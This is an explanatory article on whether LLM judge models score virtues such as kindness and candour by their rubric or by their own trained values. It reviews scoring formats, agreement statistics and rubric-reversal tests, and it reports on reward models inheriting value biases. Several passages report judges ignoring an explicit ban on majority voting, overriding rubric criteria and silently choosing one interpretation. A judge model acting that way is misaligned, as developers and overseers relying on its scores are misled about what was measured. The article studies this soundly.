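# Do judge models rate virtue by the rubric or by their own values and cultural norms?

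## How a model is asked to rate kindness, respect or candour

A judge model is a language model prompted or trained to score or compare texts. Researchers first used such models mainly to decide which of two chatbots had given the better answer. They now also use them to rate qualities that most people would call virtues, such as kindness, respect and candour. The judge receives a rubric, which consists of written criteria and a description of the scale. It has also absorbed many human opinions about what sounds kind, and its developer has usually trained it to be a polite assistant. A kindness score of 4 out of 5 could therefore reflect the rubric, the judge's own values, or a politeness norm, which is a community's shared expectation of how to word requests, refusals, praise and criticism.

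### Scores and choices

A judge model needs an item to evaluate and a criterion. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a critical review of using models as judges, adds an optional reference answer and lists three possible outputs: the result, an explanation of it, and suggestions for improving the text. When the criterion is a virtue, the item is usually a scenario and someone's reply to it.

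In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one reply and returns a number. The prompt in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026), written for ratings of general answer quality, is typical. It tells the judge to write feedback "strictly based on the given score rubric, not evaluating in general", and then give a whole number from 0 to 4. The wording is evidently meant to keep the judge from drifting towards a general opinion of the answer.

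In pairwise scoring, the judge sees two replies and picks one. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark of emotional support conversations, does not allow ties. Its judges choose A or B and mark the strength of the win with one to five plus signs. They also get a checklist with instructions to ignore the length, formatting and order of the replies.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic study of model judges, explained the drawbacks of each format. In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of competitors, so ten chatbots make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Pointwise scoring avoids this growth, but it can miss small differences, and its scores are likely to shift more when a new judge model replaces the old one. Pairwise verdicts also depend on the order of the answers. When the researchers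 swapped two nearly identical answers, GPT-4 kept the same verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. Both models are long obsolete, but the remedy works for any judge. The judge compares each pair twice, once in each order, and a win counts only if the verdicts match.

Pointwise rating of a virtue requires a more definite standard than pairwise comparison, because the judge has to determine how much kindness merits a score of 3. A pairwise judge only has to pick the kinder reply, even if both are unkind.

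### Why models took over the rating, and where the scores go

Zheng and colleagues called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly". *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) used a judge model to score 90,000 assistant turns, which would have taken people a long time to read, with ratings by five people as calibration examples. Anthropic gave a similar reason for releasing Petri, an open-source tool that automates most of the work of testing a model's behaviour, including the first reading of the transcripts.

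Judge models vary widely in price. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, compared several candidate judges with expert labels on 7,176 pairings of a response with a criterion. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting reached an F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) of 77.5% and cost $156.12. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b reached 76.3% for $1.91, and *MoReBench* used it as the judge.

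Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. That result did much to make the use of model judges respectable, but it concerned overall preference between answers on subjects such as writing, maths and coding, not ratings of kindness. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers have adopted model judges faster than they have scrutinised them. They cite work by Hu and colleagues in which judges often relied on their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt. Those criteria were qualities of prose such as fluency and relevance, and people would probably disagree less about these than about respect.

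One of the three main places these scores go is the evaluation report that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes about 4,100 simulated sessions per model, most of them in English, which a judge model scored on several dozen dimensions, including warmth, condescension, sycophancy and being a "wet blanket". Mythos 5.1 scored worse than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on warmth and on the wet-blanket measure. The judge was Mythos 5, one of the two models being compared. The finding may be sound, but a reader would want to know whose idea of warmth the scores reflect.

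Leaderboards also use judgements from models. The 2025 version of EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional intelligence in difficult role-plays, used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to compare models in pairs and converted the results into Elo scores, like those used in chess. The leaderboard's columns include warmth, empathy and moralising.

Scores are also used in training, where they probably matter most. A developer can use a judge's verdicts as feedback for another model, or as data for a reward model. A reward model is trained on preference data to give a text a single numerical score, which is then used to train other models. An ordinary reward model isn't given a rubric when it scores, so any standard of kindness it applies comes from the preferences in its training data.

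### A weak report and two replies

Suppose that a junior colleague shows a senior one a weak report. Its conclusion does not follow from its figures, and two of its tables contradict each other. In reply A, the senior colleague names both faults outright and says that the report needs rewriting before anyone else sees it. In reply B, the senior colleague praises the effort behind the draft and adds that "it might be worth another look at how the tables fit the conclusion". A judge model receives the scenario, one or both of the replies, and a short rubric, in which scores of 2 and 4 fall between the descriptions:

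| Score | Kindness | Candour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Considerate and respectful throughout | Frank about every serious fault |
| 3 | Civil, but not very considerate | Mentions the faults but blurs how serious they are |
| 1 | Dismissive or contemptuous | Hides the faults or gives a false picture of the report |

Anyone can check whether a reply mentions the tables, but readers can disagree about whether it is "considerate". Some would find reply A inconsiderate because it contains no word of thanks. Others would say it spares the junior colleague a worse embarrassment in front of a larger audience. Readers can also disagree about "respectful", since plain criticism can look like treating someone as a capable adult or like pulling rank. "Frank" depends on the setting too, though it seems more factual. Reply B is fairly frank in an office where everyone understands "worth another look" to mean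 "wrong", but communities differ a good deal on such conventions. The rubric doesn't settle these questions, so the judge has to get a standard from somewhere else. Doing so fills a gap in the rubric, which is different from overriding a rubric that does settle the question.

Real rubrics also use words that the judge has to interpret. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a compassion judge that scores from 0 to 100, with bands from "dismissive/cold" through "moderate compassion" to "exceptional empathy". The labels rank amounts of compassion, but the judge still has to know what a moderate amount looks like. The honesty judge in the same study has an easier task, because it is given the true answer and checks whether the response discloses or suppresses it. There is no comparable answer key for compassion. In Anthropic's definitions,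 a wet blanket is "excessively" discouraging, which presupposes a normal amount of discouragement, and warmth means a positive attitude even in disagreement, "if appropriate". *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of model judges in medicine, found "emotional fit" among the criteria in use.

Rubric writers have tried several ways to avoid this problem. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning tasks, requires every rubric item to be clear, to test only one thing, to be measurable as met or unmet, and not to depend on other items. These rules would allow "Points out that the tables contradict each other" but not "Is considerate". *PersonalPlan* (2026), on personalised programming lessons, warns that vague rubrics leave judges open to irrelevant influences such as length, and gives concrete descriptions of behaviour at levels 1, 3 and 5. For the weak report, level 5 on kindness might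 then read "acknowledges something the author did well and offers help with the revision". This is much easier to apply, but it means that the rubric writer, rather than the judge, has set the social standard, and has set it in favour of reply B's manner.

Other benchmarks take the standard from a source outside the judge. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which scores tone and honesty among other things, the judge must first quote the words in the prompt that show each constraint on a good answer, so that it does not score from its own knowledge. Its designers also revised the rubric over several rounds, until the judge's scores matched those of annotators from the regions concerned. *JaleesBench* (2026), a test of AI assistants as spiritual company for Muslims, ties each scenario to verses and hadith (reports of the Prophet's words and deeds) from a thirteenth-century compilation, explicitly to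 keep the judge from falling back on "the evaluator's priors". The judge must still decide what a passage on gentleness, for example, implies for a conversation with a chatbot.

### Words that describe and evaluate at once

In 1985 Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" for a concept that both describes and evaluates, such as "considerate", "kind", "tactful" or "cruel". "Good" and "wrong" are thin concepts because they praise or condemn with very little description. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* explains that, in Williams's terms, thick concepts are both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding". Whether they apply depends on the facts, and when they do apply, they usually give someone a reason to act.

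A rubric writer needs to know whether the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick word can be separated. Philippa Foot argued that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect must also accept that it is rude, so a description can be enough to establish the evaluation. Her description includes the word "respect", however, so it doesn't help a judge that is unsure what respect requires. John McDowell argued that no neutral description will pick out exactly the cases to which a thick word applies. On his view, an outsider who doesn't grasp the point of calling things "chaste" could not predict how insiders would use the word in a new case. If McDowell is right, no checklist of behaviours can fully replace "considerate", and every judge, human or machine, needs some grasp of why people value consideration. Philosophers who treat a thick word as a neutral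 description plus an attitude can hope for more from a long enough checklist, and the dispute is still open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* adds that many thick concepts carry culturally specific information, so two societies may have different concepts of courage. It also treats "honest" as a borderline case that may be purely descriptive, which fits the relative ease of writing a rubric for honesty.

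A model learns what words like "kindness", "respect" and "candour" mean partly from its main body of training text and partly from post-training, the stage that follows. Anthropic, for example, says it uses post-training to make Claude an assistant that behaves according to the values in a document called its constitution. A model's post-training persona is the stable manner and priorities it acquires in this stage. Developers are not obliged to remove this persona before using the model as a judge, and they usually do not.

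A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a base model, data or training methods, such as GPT, Claude, Gemini or Llama. There is some evidence that families favour different virtues. *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) gave nine families a questionnaire of moral dilemmas and scored their answers from 0 to 100 on five virtues. Claude models averaged 83 on courage and 73 on temperance, while GPT models averaged 76 on courage and 82 on temperance. These scores describe the models' own choices, though, and a model that chooses boldly won't necessarily mark down someone else's cautious reply.

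### What agreement between judges is worth

Researchers usually check a judge by comparing its labels with those of people or of another judge. The obvious measure is the percentage of items on which the two agree, and for virtue ratings it can mislead badly. Take 100 replies that two judges label as respectful or disrespectful:

| | Judge 2: respectful | Judge 2: disrespectful |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge 1: respectful** | 95 | 2 |
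| **Judge 1: disrespectful** | 3 | 0 |

They agree on 95% of the replies. Yet between them they flagged five replies as disrespectful, and not one of the five was the same. Chance-corrected agreement is agreement beyond what the judges' label frequencies would produce by luck. For two judges the common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Judge 1 labels 97% of the replies "respectful" and judge 2 labels 98% of them "respectful". If they labelled at random at those rates, they would agree on 0.97 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.951 of the replies. Kappa is then (0.95 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about −0.02, which is no better than chance. If each judge had used each label half the time, chance agreement would have been 0.5, and the same 95% observed agreement would have given a kappa of 0.90.

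AI assistants are polite most of the time, so a random sample of their replies is likely to resemble the table more than the balanced case. A low kappa on such a sample does not prove that the judges are poor, because the sample may contain too few rude replies to test them. For more than two raters, researchers use Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. On a 1 to 5 scale, they also need a version that treats 4 versus 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5, which the basic formula does not do.

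With this correction, 80% raw agreement becomes a kappa of 0.6 if each of two answers wins about half the time and there are no ties. *HEARSAYBENCH* reports a kappa of 0.81 between its judge and the regional annotators, which is high, but the rubric had been revised to increase that agreement.

A high kappa doesn't show how the judge arrived at its scores. Suppose the human raters of the weak report dislike blunt criticism and give reply A a 2 for kindness. A judge model with the same dislike will also give it a 2, so the scores will agree even if the rubric influenced neither of them.

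## When a judge overrides its rubric and when it only fills a gap

A judge biased against blunt criticism may still be following the rubric when it gives reply A a 2 for kindness, because the rubric for the weak report leaves the meaning of "considerate" open and the low score fits one defensible reading. Suppose the rubric writer adds the line "Do not reward softening". On the candour scale, reply A should then get a 5 because it names both faults outright, and reply B should get a 3 because it blurs how serious they are. A judge that gives A a 3 and B a 4, and comments that B "delivers its criticism constructively", is overriding the rubric.

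A judge overrides its rubric when it gives a score that no reasonable reading of the rubric allows, and does so because of a standard of its own. That standard would push its scores in the same direction on other replies of that kind. A judge fills a gap when the rubric allows several scores and the judge chooses among them by a standard the rubric doesn't supply. The resulting score can't contradict the rubric, though the rubric's writer may still dislike it.

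Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give this boundary a mathematical form for comparisons on several criteria. A rubric supports a verdict only if every weighting of the criteria that it permits produces the same winner. Say that A scores 5 for candour and 3 for kindness, while B scores 3 for candour and 5 for kindness. If candour has weight w and kindness has weight 1 − w, A's lead is

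2w − 2(1 − w) = 4w − 2

A wins if w, the weight on candour, is above one half, and B wins if it is below. A rubric that lists the two virtues without weights allows either result, so a judge that picks B has filled a gap. If the rubric also requires candour to count for at least 60%, A leads by at least 0.4, and a judge that picks B has overridden the rubric.

### Other explanations for the same score

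A judge may give reply B a surprising score without applying a rival standard. The table applies each explanation to the weak report when the rubric includes "Do not reward softening".

| Explanation | What the judge does | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric override | Scores B above A for candour, and favours other softened replies too | The preference persists although the judge can restate the rule and say which faults B blurs |
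| Gap-filling | Gives B a 5 for kindness because it counts praise for effort as consideration, not softening | The preference goes away once the rubric settles whether praise counts |
| Severity | Gives A a 4 and B a 2 for candour | The judge also scores unrelated replies a point lower than other judges do |
| Random noise | Gives B a 4 in one run and a 3 in the next | Repeated runs of the same prompt disagree |
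| Misreading | Believes that B states plainly that the tables contradict each other | The judge gets the facts wrong when it has to list the faults each reply names |
| Preference for familiar text | Favours B because it resembles the judge's own writing | The bonus shrinks when B is just as soft but in an unfamiliar style |

A judge that can't tell whether a reply meets a requirement may score it wrongly without overriding the requirement, and such mistakes are common enough to explain many apparent overrides. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,486 single rubric items, each used to check whether a response satisfied one requirement of an instruction. On the easier items, the small model Qwen2.5-7B reached a balanced accuracy of about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. On the harder items, where four judges had failed to agree, GPT-4o scored 56%, Gemini 3 Pro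 83% and o3 85%, although o3 had an advantage because it had helped to set the reference labels.

The effect of familiar text on a judge's scores is harder to separate from the effect of a soft tone, because AI assistants tend to write softly. A researcher would need to have the judge score blunt replies in an assistant's usual style and gentle replies in another style, then check whether the scores followed tone or familiarity.

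### Splitting a score into parts

A simple equation separates most of these explanations:

score = merit under the rubric + judge severity + judge-by-style interaction + noise

Merit depends only on the reply, while severity depends only on the judge and is negative for a strict one. The interaction is what a particular judge adds or subtracts for a particular style, such as softened criticism. Noise varies from run to run.

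Here are two judges' candour scores, leaving out noise. Judge 1 scores exactly by merit. Judge 2 appears twice, first with only a severity of −1, then with an added interaction of −2 for blunt replies and +2 for softened ones.

| | Reply A (blunt) | Reply B (softened) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Judge 2, severity only | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Judge 2, severity and interaction | 2 | 4 | 3 |

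Severity lowers both replies' scores by one point, so A still leads by two. With the interaction, B leads by two instead. Judge 2's average is 3 in both rows, so comparing only the judges' averages would show a slightly strict judge and hide the reversal.

The interaction shows up as a difference between the two judges' gaps. Judge 1's gap between A and B is 2. If judge 2 differs only in severity, its gap is also 2 and the difference is zero. With the interaction, judge 2's gap is −2 and the difference is 4. Merit and severity both cancel in this calculation, but it can't detect a bonus for softness that both judges share, so some cases need a score that the rubric determines indisputably.

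Severity can be harmful. If a developer rejects every reply that scores below 3, judge 2's severity alone is enough to get reply B rejected. Severity also distorts rankings when different judges score different replies.

Psychologists have long used a more careful version of the equation for human examiners, the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits it to model judges of summaries:

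log [P(c + 1) / P(c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

The left side is the log of the odds that a judge gives the score c + 1 rather than c. θ is the quality of the text, ρ the severity of the judge, δ the difficulty of scoring well on that dimension, and τ the difficulty of that step on the scale. Working with odds avoids assuming that the step from 4 to 5 is as large as the step from 2 to 3. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the same family of models to ratings of hate speech, where a more severe rater has a higher threshold for calling a comment hateful.

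The basic model has no interaction term. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that constant severity may be unrealistic when a rater is biased towards particular subjects, which is the problem with judge 2. In the Rasch tradition, poor fit is informative, so a judge whose scores no single severity can explain merits closer study. Even a well-measured interaction does not show whether the judge overrode the rubric or filled a gap in it, because that depends on what the rubric settled.

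### Four tests, and what they have found

If a researcher replaces "Do not reward softening" with "Reward softening" and keeps reply B unchanged, a judge that follows the rubric should raise B's score. A judge that favors softness regardless of the rubric would score B high under both rules.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, ran a version of this test on safety judgements. Five judges read records of what AI agents had done and labelled each one safe or unsafe under a written policy. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, depending on the judge. Of 516 changed verdicts, 515 went from unsafe to safe, as they should have, so the judges were clearly using the policy. But they also reacted to changes in wording that should not have mattered. Policy rewrites that three annotators had certified as equivalent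 in meaning changed up to 9.1% more verdicts than simple reruns did. For GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest judge in the study, the rewrites changed no more verdicts than reruns did.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, got a much worse result from a much weaker judge, Qwen2.5-7B. They took answers to 1,000 medical conversations and reversed the criterion that each answer had to meet. The judge reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's.

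Renumbering the scale is a purer test, because the criteria stay the same. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, turned "5 = Excellent" into "1 = Excellent" and converted the scores back afterwards. They also ran the original rubric twice, to learn how often each judge agreed with itself, and subtracted:

deficit = agreement between identical runs − agreement after reversal

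When judges scored summaries on a reversed scale, Gemma-4-31B's agreement was about 81%, a deficit of about 17 points from its 98% agreement with itself. For gpt-5.4, agreement was about 82%, a deficit of about 4 points from its self-agreement of 86%. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, 30 of the 35 deficits exceeded 2 points. These judges departed from the rubric, but "override" would be the wrong word because favoring high numbers is hardly a view about what makes a good summary.

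**One test is to change the reply and keep the rubric.** Scores should change when an edit is relevant to the criterion and stay the same when it isn't. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, where seven judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. With cut-offs chosen to make the judges stable enough, verdicts stayed the same under 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed under only 31.9% of the relevant ones. The judges noticed more often when a claim was extended to more situations than when it was made more confident, for example by removing a hedge. A judge of the weak report needs to notice changes in hedging, although the study did not test virtue.

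The test is harder to set up for virtue ratings. Chen and colleagues note that a change of register is irrelevant if the criterion is accuracy but relevant if it is tone. Rewording can also change how kind a response is, so a researcher testing kindness ratings can't treat it as a neutral edit.

Bagaria and colleagues also changed the reply. For each of 493 usable pairs, another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one medical answer that met a rubric item and one that violated it. Qwen2.5-7B correctly reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of the pairs. Ordinary errors could produce a rate this low without any override. If a judge is right about 65% of the time on each answer, as in the *RUBRICEVAL* result, and its errors are independent, it will get both answers of a pair right about 0.65 × 0.65 = 42% of the time. That is close to 37.7%, though the comparison is rough because the two benchmarks differ.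 The lower figures for reversed rubrics fit a judge that favors the same answers whatever the rubric requires. They also fit a small model that handles negated criteria badly, and some of the reversed criteria may themselves be faulty, since Mistral-7B wrote those too.

**One test changes only the cultural setting.** The researcher changes where the office is but keeps both replies and the language of the prompt. If everyone there takes "worth another look" to mean "wrong", reply B is more candid and its score should rise, unless the rubric tells the judge to go by the literal wording. In that case the score should stay at 3. A judge whose scores never move may be following that instruction, or it may be applying one community's politeness norm everywhere.

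If the rubric and reply stay the same and only the judge changes, any change in the score beyond noise must come from the judge. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) used five judges, one per training run, to train the same small model on the same medical rubrics. The trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on a health benchmark, up from 0.257 before training. The choice of judge therefore changed the score by up to 0.043, about half the 0.082 gain from the best run.

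In one case, two judge models disagreed about an answer to whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. An essential rubric item required a clear statement that they should not, but the answer argued that overriding the refusal could be justified. GPT-4o-mini gave the answer 4.99 out of 5, and a DeepSeek model gave it 1.96.

This result may simply reflect leniency, although it looks as if the judge preferred the answer's ethics to the rubric's. Liu and colleagues examined 25,600 training answers, and in the quarter where the two judges' scores differed most, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher score 99.61% of the time. The prompt also listed the rubric items without weights, so GPT-4o-mini may have lacked the information to identify the essential one. One could test for override by reversing the ethical requirement and checking whether the judge still favoured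 the same answer.

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found far smaller differences between judges. Six judge configurations from the GPT and Claude families gave 3,456 verdicts on 24 open-ended exam questions from Taiwan. The answer accounted for 95.6% of the variance in scores, the interaction between answer and judge for 4.3%, and the judge's overall severity for 0.2%. On average, judges differed by 2.1% of full marks within a family and 3.9% across families.

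When Lin removed the detailed criteria but kept the official answer, reliability did not change measurably (0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with the answer alone). Without the official answer, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. Rating kindness is closer to marking an essay than to checking an official answer, and the essays got nearly the same marks whoever wrote them, even under a rubric with 26 levels. No human examiner scored the essays, so it is unclear whether they were equally good or the judges could not tell them apart.

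### An explicit ban

Pan, Xia and colleagues provide the clearest demonstration of judges disobeying a scoring instruction, though their test did not involve virtue. They gave six open-weight judges a table showing which of two responses was better on each of five criteria. A response could win only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each response was better on something, the judge had to answer "underdetermined". The prompt banned majority voting.

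Every judge got all 2,855 straightforward cases right, which largely rules out misreading. But on 1,345 conflicts, they named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time. Swapping the order of the responses filtered out choices that depended on position. In the 577 cases where a judge chose the same response in both orders, it always chose the one that won on more criteria. The judges therefore sometimes applied this banned rule even though they could handle the format and had the right information. In a further test of three models with reasoning switched on, violations fell to 2 in 9,720 judgements.

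The researchers also used 23 pairs of chatbot answers in which four people agreed that each answer was better than the other in helpfulness, truthfulness or harmlessness. Even with reasoning, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid trials under the same explicit rule. It applied the rule correctly every time, but to its own scores for the criteria, which differed from the people's. A judge of virtue can likewise follow every instruction about combining kindness with candour and still score kindness by its own idea of it.

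### Ambiguity collapse

When Pan, Xia and colleagues left the rule for trade-offs open, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 176 of 400 conflicts. In 119 of these it did not state the assumption that decided the result, so a reader of the verdict could not see that it had filled a gap. When the rule was explicit, it picked no winners.

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) describe a broader version of the problem in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*. Ambiguity collapse occurs when a model picks one of several legitimate interpretations of a term, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally negotiate its meaning. They distinguish ambiguity from vagueness. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it could refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. Even after someone specifies emotional harm, it remains vague how much distress is enough. "Considerate" is both ambiguous and vague, because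 people disagree about what it requires of reply A, and even if they agreed, there would be no obvious point at which a reply earns a 5.

One example from Gur-Arieh and colleagues is a rubric that OpenAI uses to detect political bias in ChatGPT. It relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage", which people from different political traditions understand differently. A judge model has to choose one reading to return a score. The researchers call this "normative smuggling", because the score looks like a neutral measurement but depends on a value judgement.

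People settle contested terms all the time, and the paper accepts that models often have to do so to be useful. It argues that models raise a particular concern because a single model applies its interpretation on a huge scale, its confident prose discourages second thoughts, and nobody can appeal its interpretation as they could a court's. For the same reason, the paper does not treat agreement among judge models as a solution. If every model took "considerate" to require praise, the scores would be consistent, and it would be even harder to notice that the models had chosen an interpretation.

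A judge could instead report that reply B earns a 5 if consideration means sparing feelings and a 3 if it means giving fair warning. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe a content-moderation system that runs several paraphrases of a policy and sends a case to human reviewers when the verdicts conflict. This would catch a reading that changes with the paraphrase, but not one that the judge applies to every paraphrase.

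### The argument for leakage

The claim that a judge's own values affect virtue scores rests on the argument that virtue words leave gaps in a rubric, which judges systematically fill from their training, so the scores partly measure the judge.

A critic of the opening premise can object that a careful writer can close a rubric's gaps. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), which scores how well AI agents adhere to particular values, requires its judge to rely on observable evidence and apply a fixed rubric. The judge matched the scores of three psychologists exactly on 91.8% of item ratings. Where they differed, the judge most often gave full credit for a criterion that a psychologist thought was only partly met. This objection is fairly strong, and it suggests that leakage depends more on the rubric than on the word "virtue". It applies less to short rubrics such as the one for the weak report, and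 a definition that removes ambiguity can still leave the border between two scores vague.

When a rubric leaves a gap, a judge might take its standard from the scenario or from worked examples in the prompt, or it might decline to choose, as GPT-6.1-sol did in 224 of the 400 open conflicts. But a pointwise rubric that requires a number from 1 to 5 doesn't let the judge decline. If the prompt also offers no guidance, the standard can only come from training, so the premise is almost trivially true. That doesn't settle which part of training is responsible or whether the resulting standard is good.

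The word "systematically" matters more. If a judge filled each gap at random, the effects would average out over many replies and count as noise. Weng and colleagues found that the cases where rewording changed a verdict hardly overlapped between judges, which could mean that the judges are erratic or, equally, that each has its own consistent sensitivities. The 577 majority choices show that a judge can apply a standard it wasn't asked to use with perfect consistency, but that standard concerned how to count criteria. To show the same for kindness, a study would need to find a judge favouring one style across many different replies, beyond what reruns and other judges' scores would predict.

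Even if all the premises hold, "partly" could mean a very small part. A judge may also fill a gap exactly as the rubric's writer would have done, in which case its training has helped. In Lin's data, the judge and the interaction together made up only 4.5% of the variance, which seems to suggest the effect is small. But that share depends on how much the answers differ in merit, and exam answers, which can be right or wrong, differ much more in merit than polite assistants' replies differ in kindness. If the variance due to merit in Lin's data were a tenth as large and the judges behaved as before, the share would rise from 4.5% to about 32%.

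## Where a judge's values come from

When a judge model fills a gap in a rubric with a standard from its training, that standard may come from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text, or from the post-training that follows. There is good evidence that pretraining affects scores, but it comes from reward models scoring single words. For post-training, there is evidence that models from different companies have different priorities and interpret the same rules differently. Hardly anyone has tested whether a model's priorities explain its verdicts.

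### Love, freedom and the base model

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model on pairs of replies that people or other models have ranked. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked to what extent the base model's values remain after this training.

Their method, exhaustive token search, has a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some of the same researchers had earlier compared two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama favored variants of "Freedom".

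To test whether this pattern was general, the researchers used a dictionary that psychologists compiled and validated. It sorts words into agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "freedom", "ability"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). They wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and ran them on ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. Scoring whole vocabularies 54 times would have taken too much computing, so here they scored only the dictionary's words and compared the median ranks of agency and communion words.

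The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. If the models had simply given certain words high scores, they would have ranked those words high both times. The group averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Two bell curves that far apart overlap by about 84%.

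The Llama-based models also lean toward agency only in comparison with the Gemma-based models. Both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

A second dictionary, of moral vocabulary, includes a category for care, the closest of these measures to kindness. Gemma-based models ranked care words higher than Llama-based models did when asked about the best thing, and lower when asked about the worst. The results for authority, loyalty and sanctity are harder to interpret, because the group that ranked each category's words higher as the best thing also ranked them higher as the worst.

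Three of the four Gemma-based reward models had 27 billion parameters, while the Llama-based ones had 3 or 8 billion, so model size could have contributed to the split. The researchers therefore looked for the same split in two base models of similar size, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so they could check directly how likely each model was to answer "love" or "success". The split appeared in both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions that had only been pretrained.

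They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward model in its own right. In the standard theory, training a model on a reward r multiplies the probability of each answer by an amount that grows with its reward:

P_new(answer) ∝ P_old(answer) × exp(β × r(answer))

Here β sets how strongly the reward counts. Taking logarithms, the reward is proportional to log P_new − log P_old, plus a constant. One can therefore ask what reward would have turned Gemma into Llama, even though nobody trained one from the other. The raw difference overstates the importance of junk tokens that neither model would ever produce, so the researchers weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

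score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Suppose Gemma gives a word a probability of 20% and Llama gives it 40%. The score is the average probability, 0.3, times the log difference, 0.69, or about 0.21. If a junk token's probability goes from one in a billion to one in a million, its log difference is ten times as large, but its score is only about 0.000003.

Among 85,517 tokens, "Freedom" ranked first, and only a formatting mark ranked below "Love". The researchers then compared instruction-tuned models from both families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with model size.

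This traces the split back to pretraining but doesn't show what in pretraining caused it, because nobody changed the text that Gemma or Llama learned from. Feng and colleagues had changed the training text in an earlier experiment. According to *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025), they found that further pretraining could push a model towards a political ideology, and that the ideologies models acquired in pretraining affected how they treated different identity groups in later tasks.

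### How far preference data removes the difference

If reward models inherit values, enough human preference data might still overwrite them. Christian and colleagues tested this by training their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. They used the Bradley-Terry rule, which is standard for reward models:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If reply A scores one point higher than reply B, the model predicts that A will be chosen 73% of the time. A two-point lead raises that to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices. If few pairs in the data compare a communal answer with an agentic one, training probably changes little about how the model scores that contrast. This may be why the base model's leaning lasts, although the study did not test this.

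When the two models were trained on about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between them was widest at the start and narrowed over the first 4,000 steps. It stabilised about a third of the way through training but did not close. The models had moved towards each other. The Gemma-based one came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, and the Llama-based one came to score "families" higher and "accuracy" lower.

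The researchers repeated the training with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. The amount of data mattered, but its source made little difference. Roughly 100,000 pairs or more seemed necessary to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned even further towards communion than Gemma. Its gap did not narrow at all on the Skywork data, and it still differed from both of the others after training on 100,000 pairs.

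Two reward models from another team still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. But that team had deliberately preserved the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its leanings. The researchers' own runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Training all the weights might have reduced the gap further.

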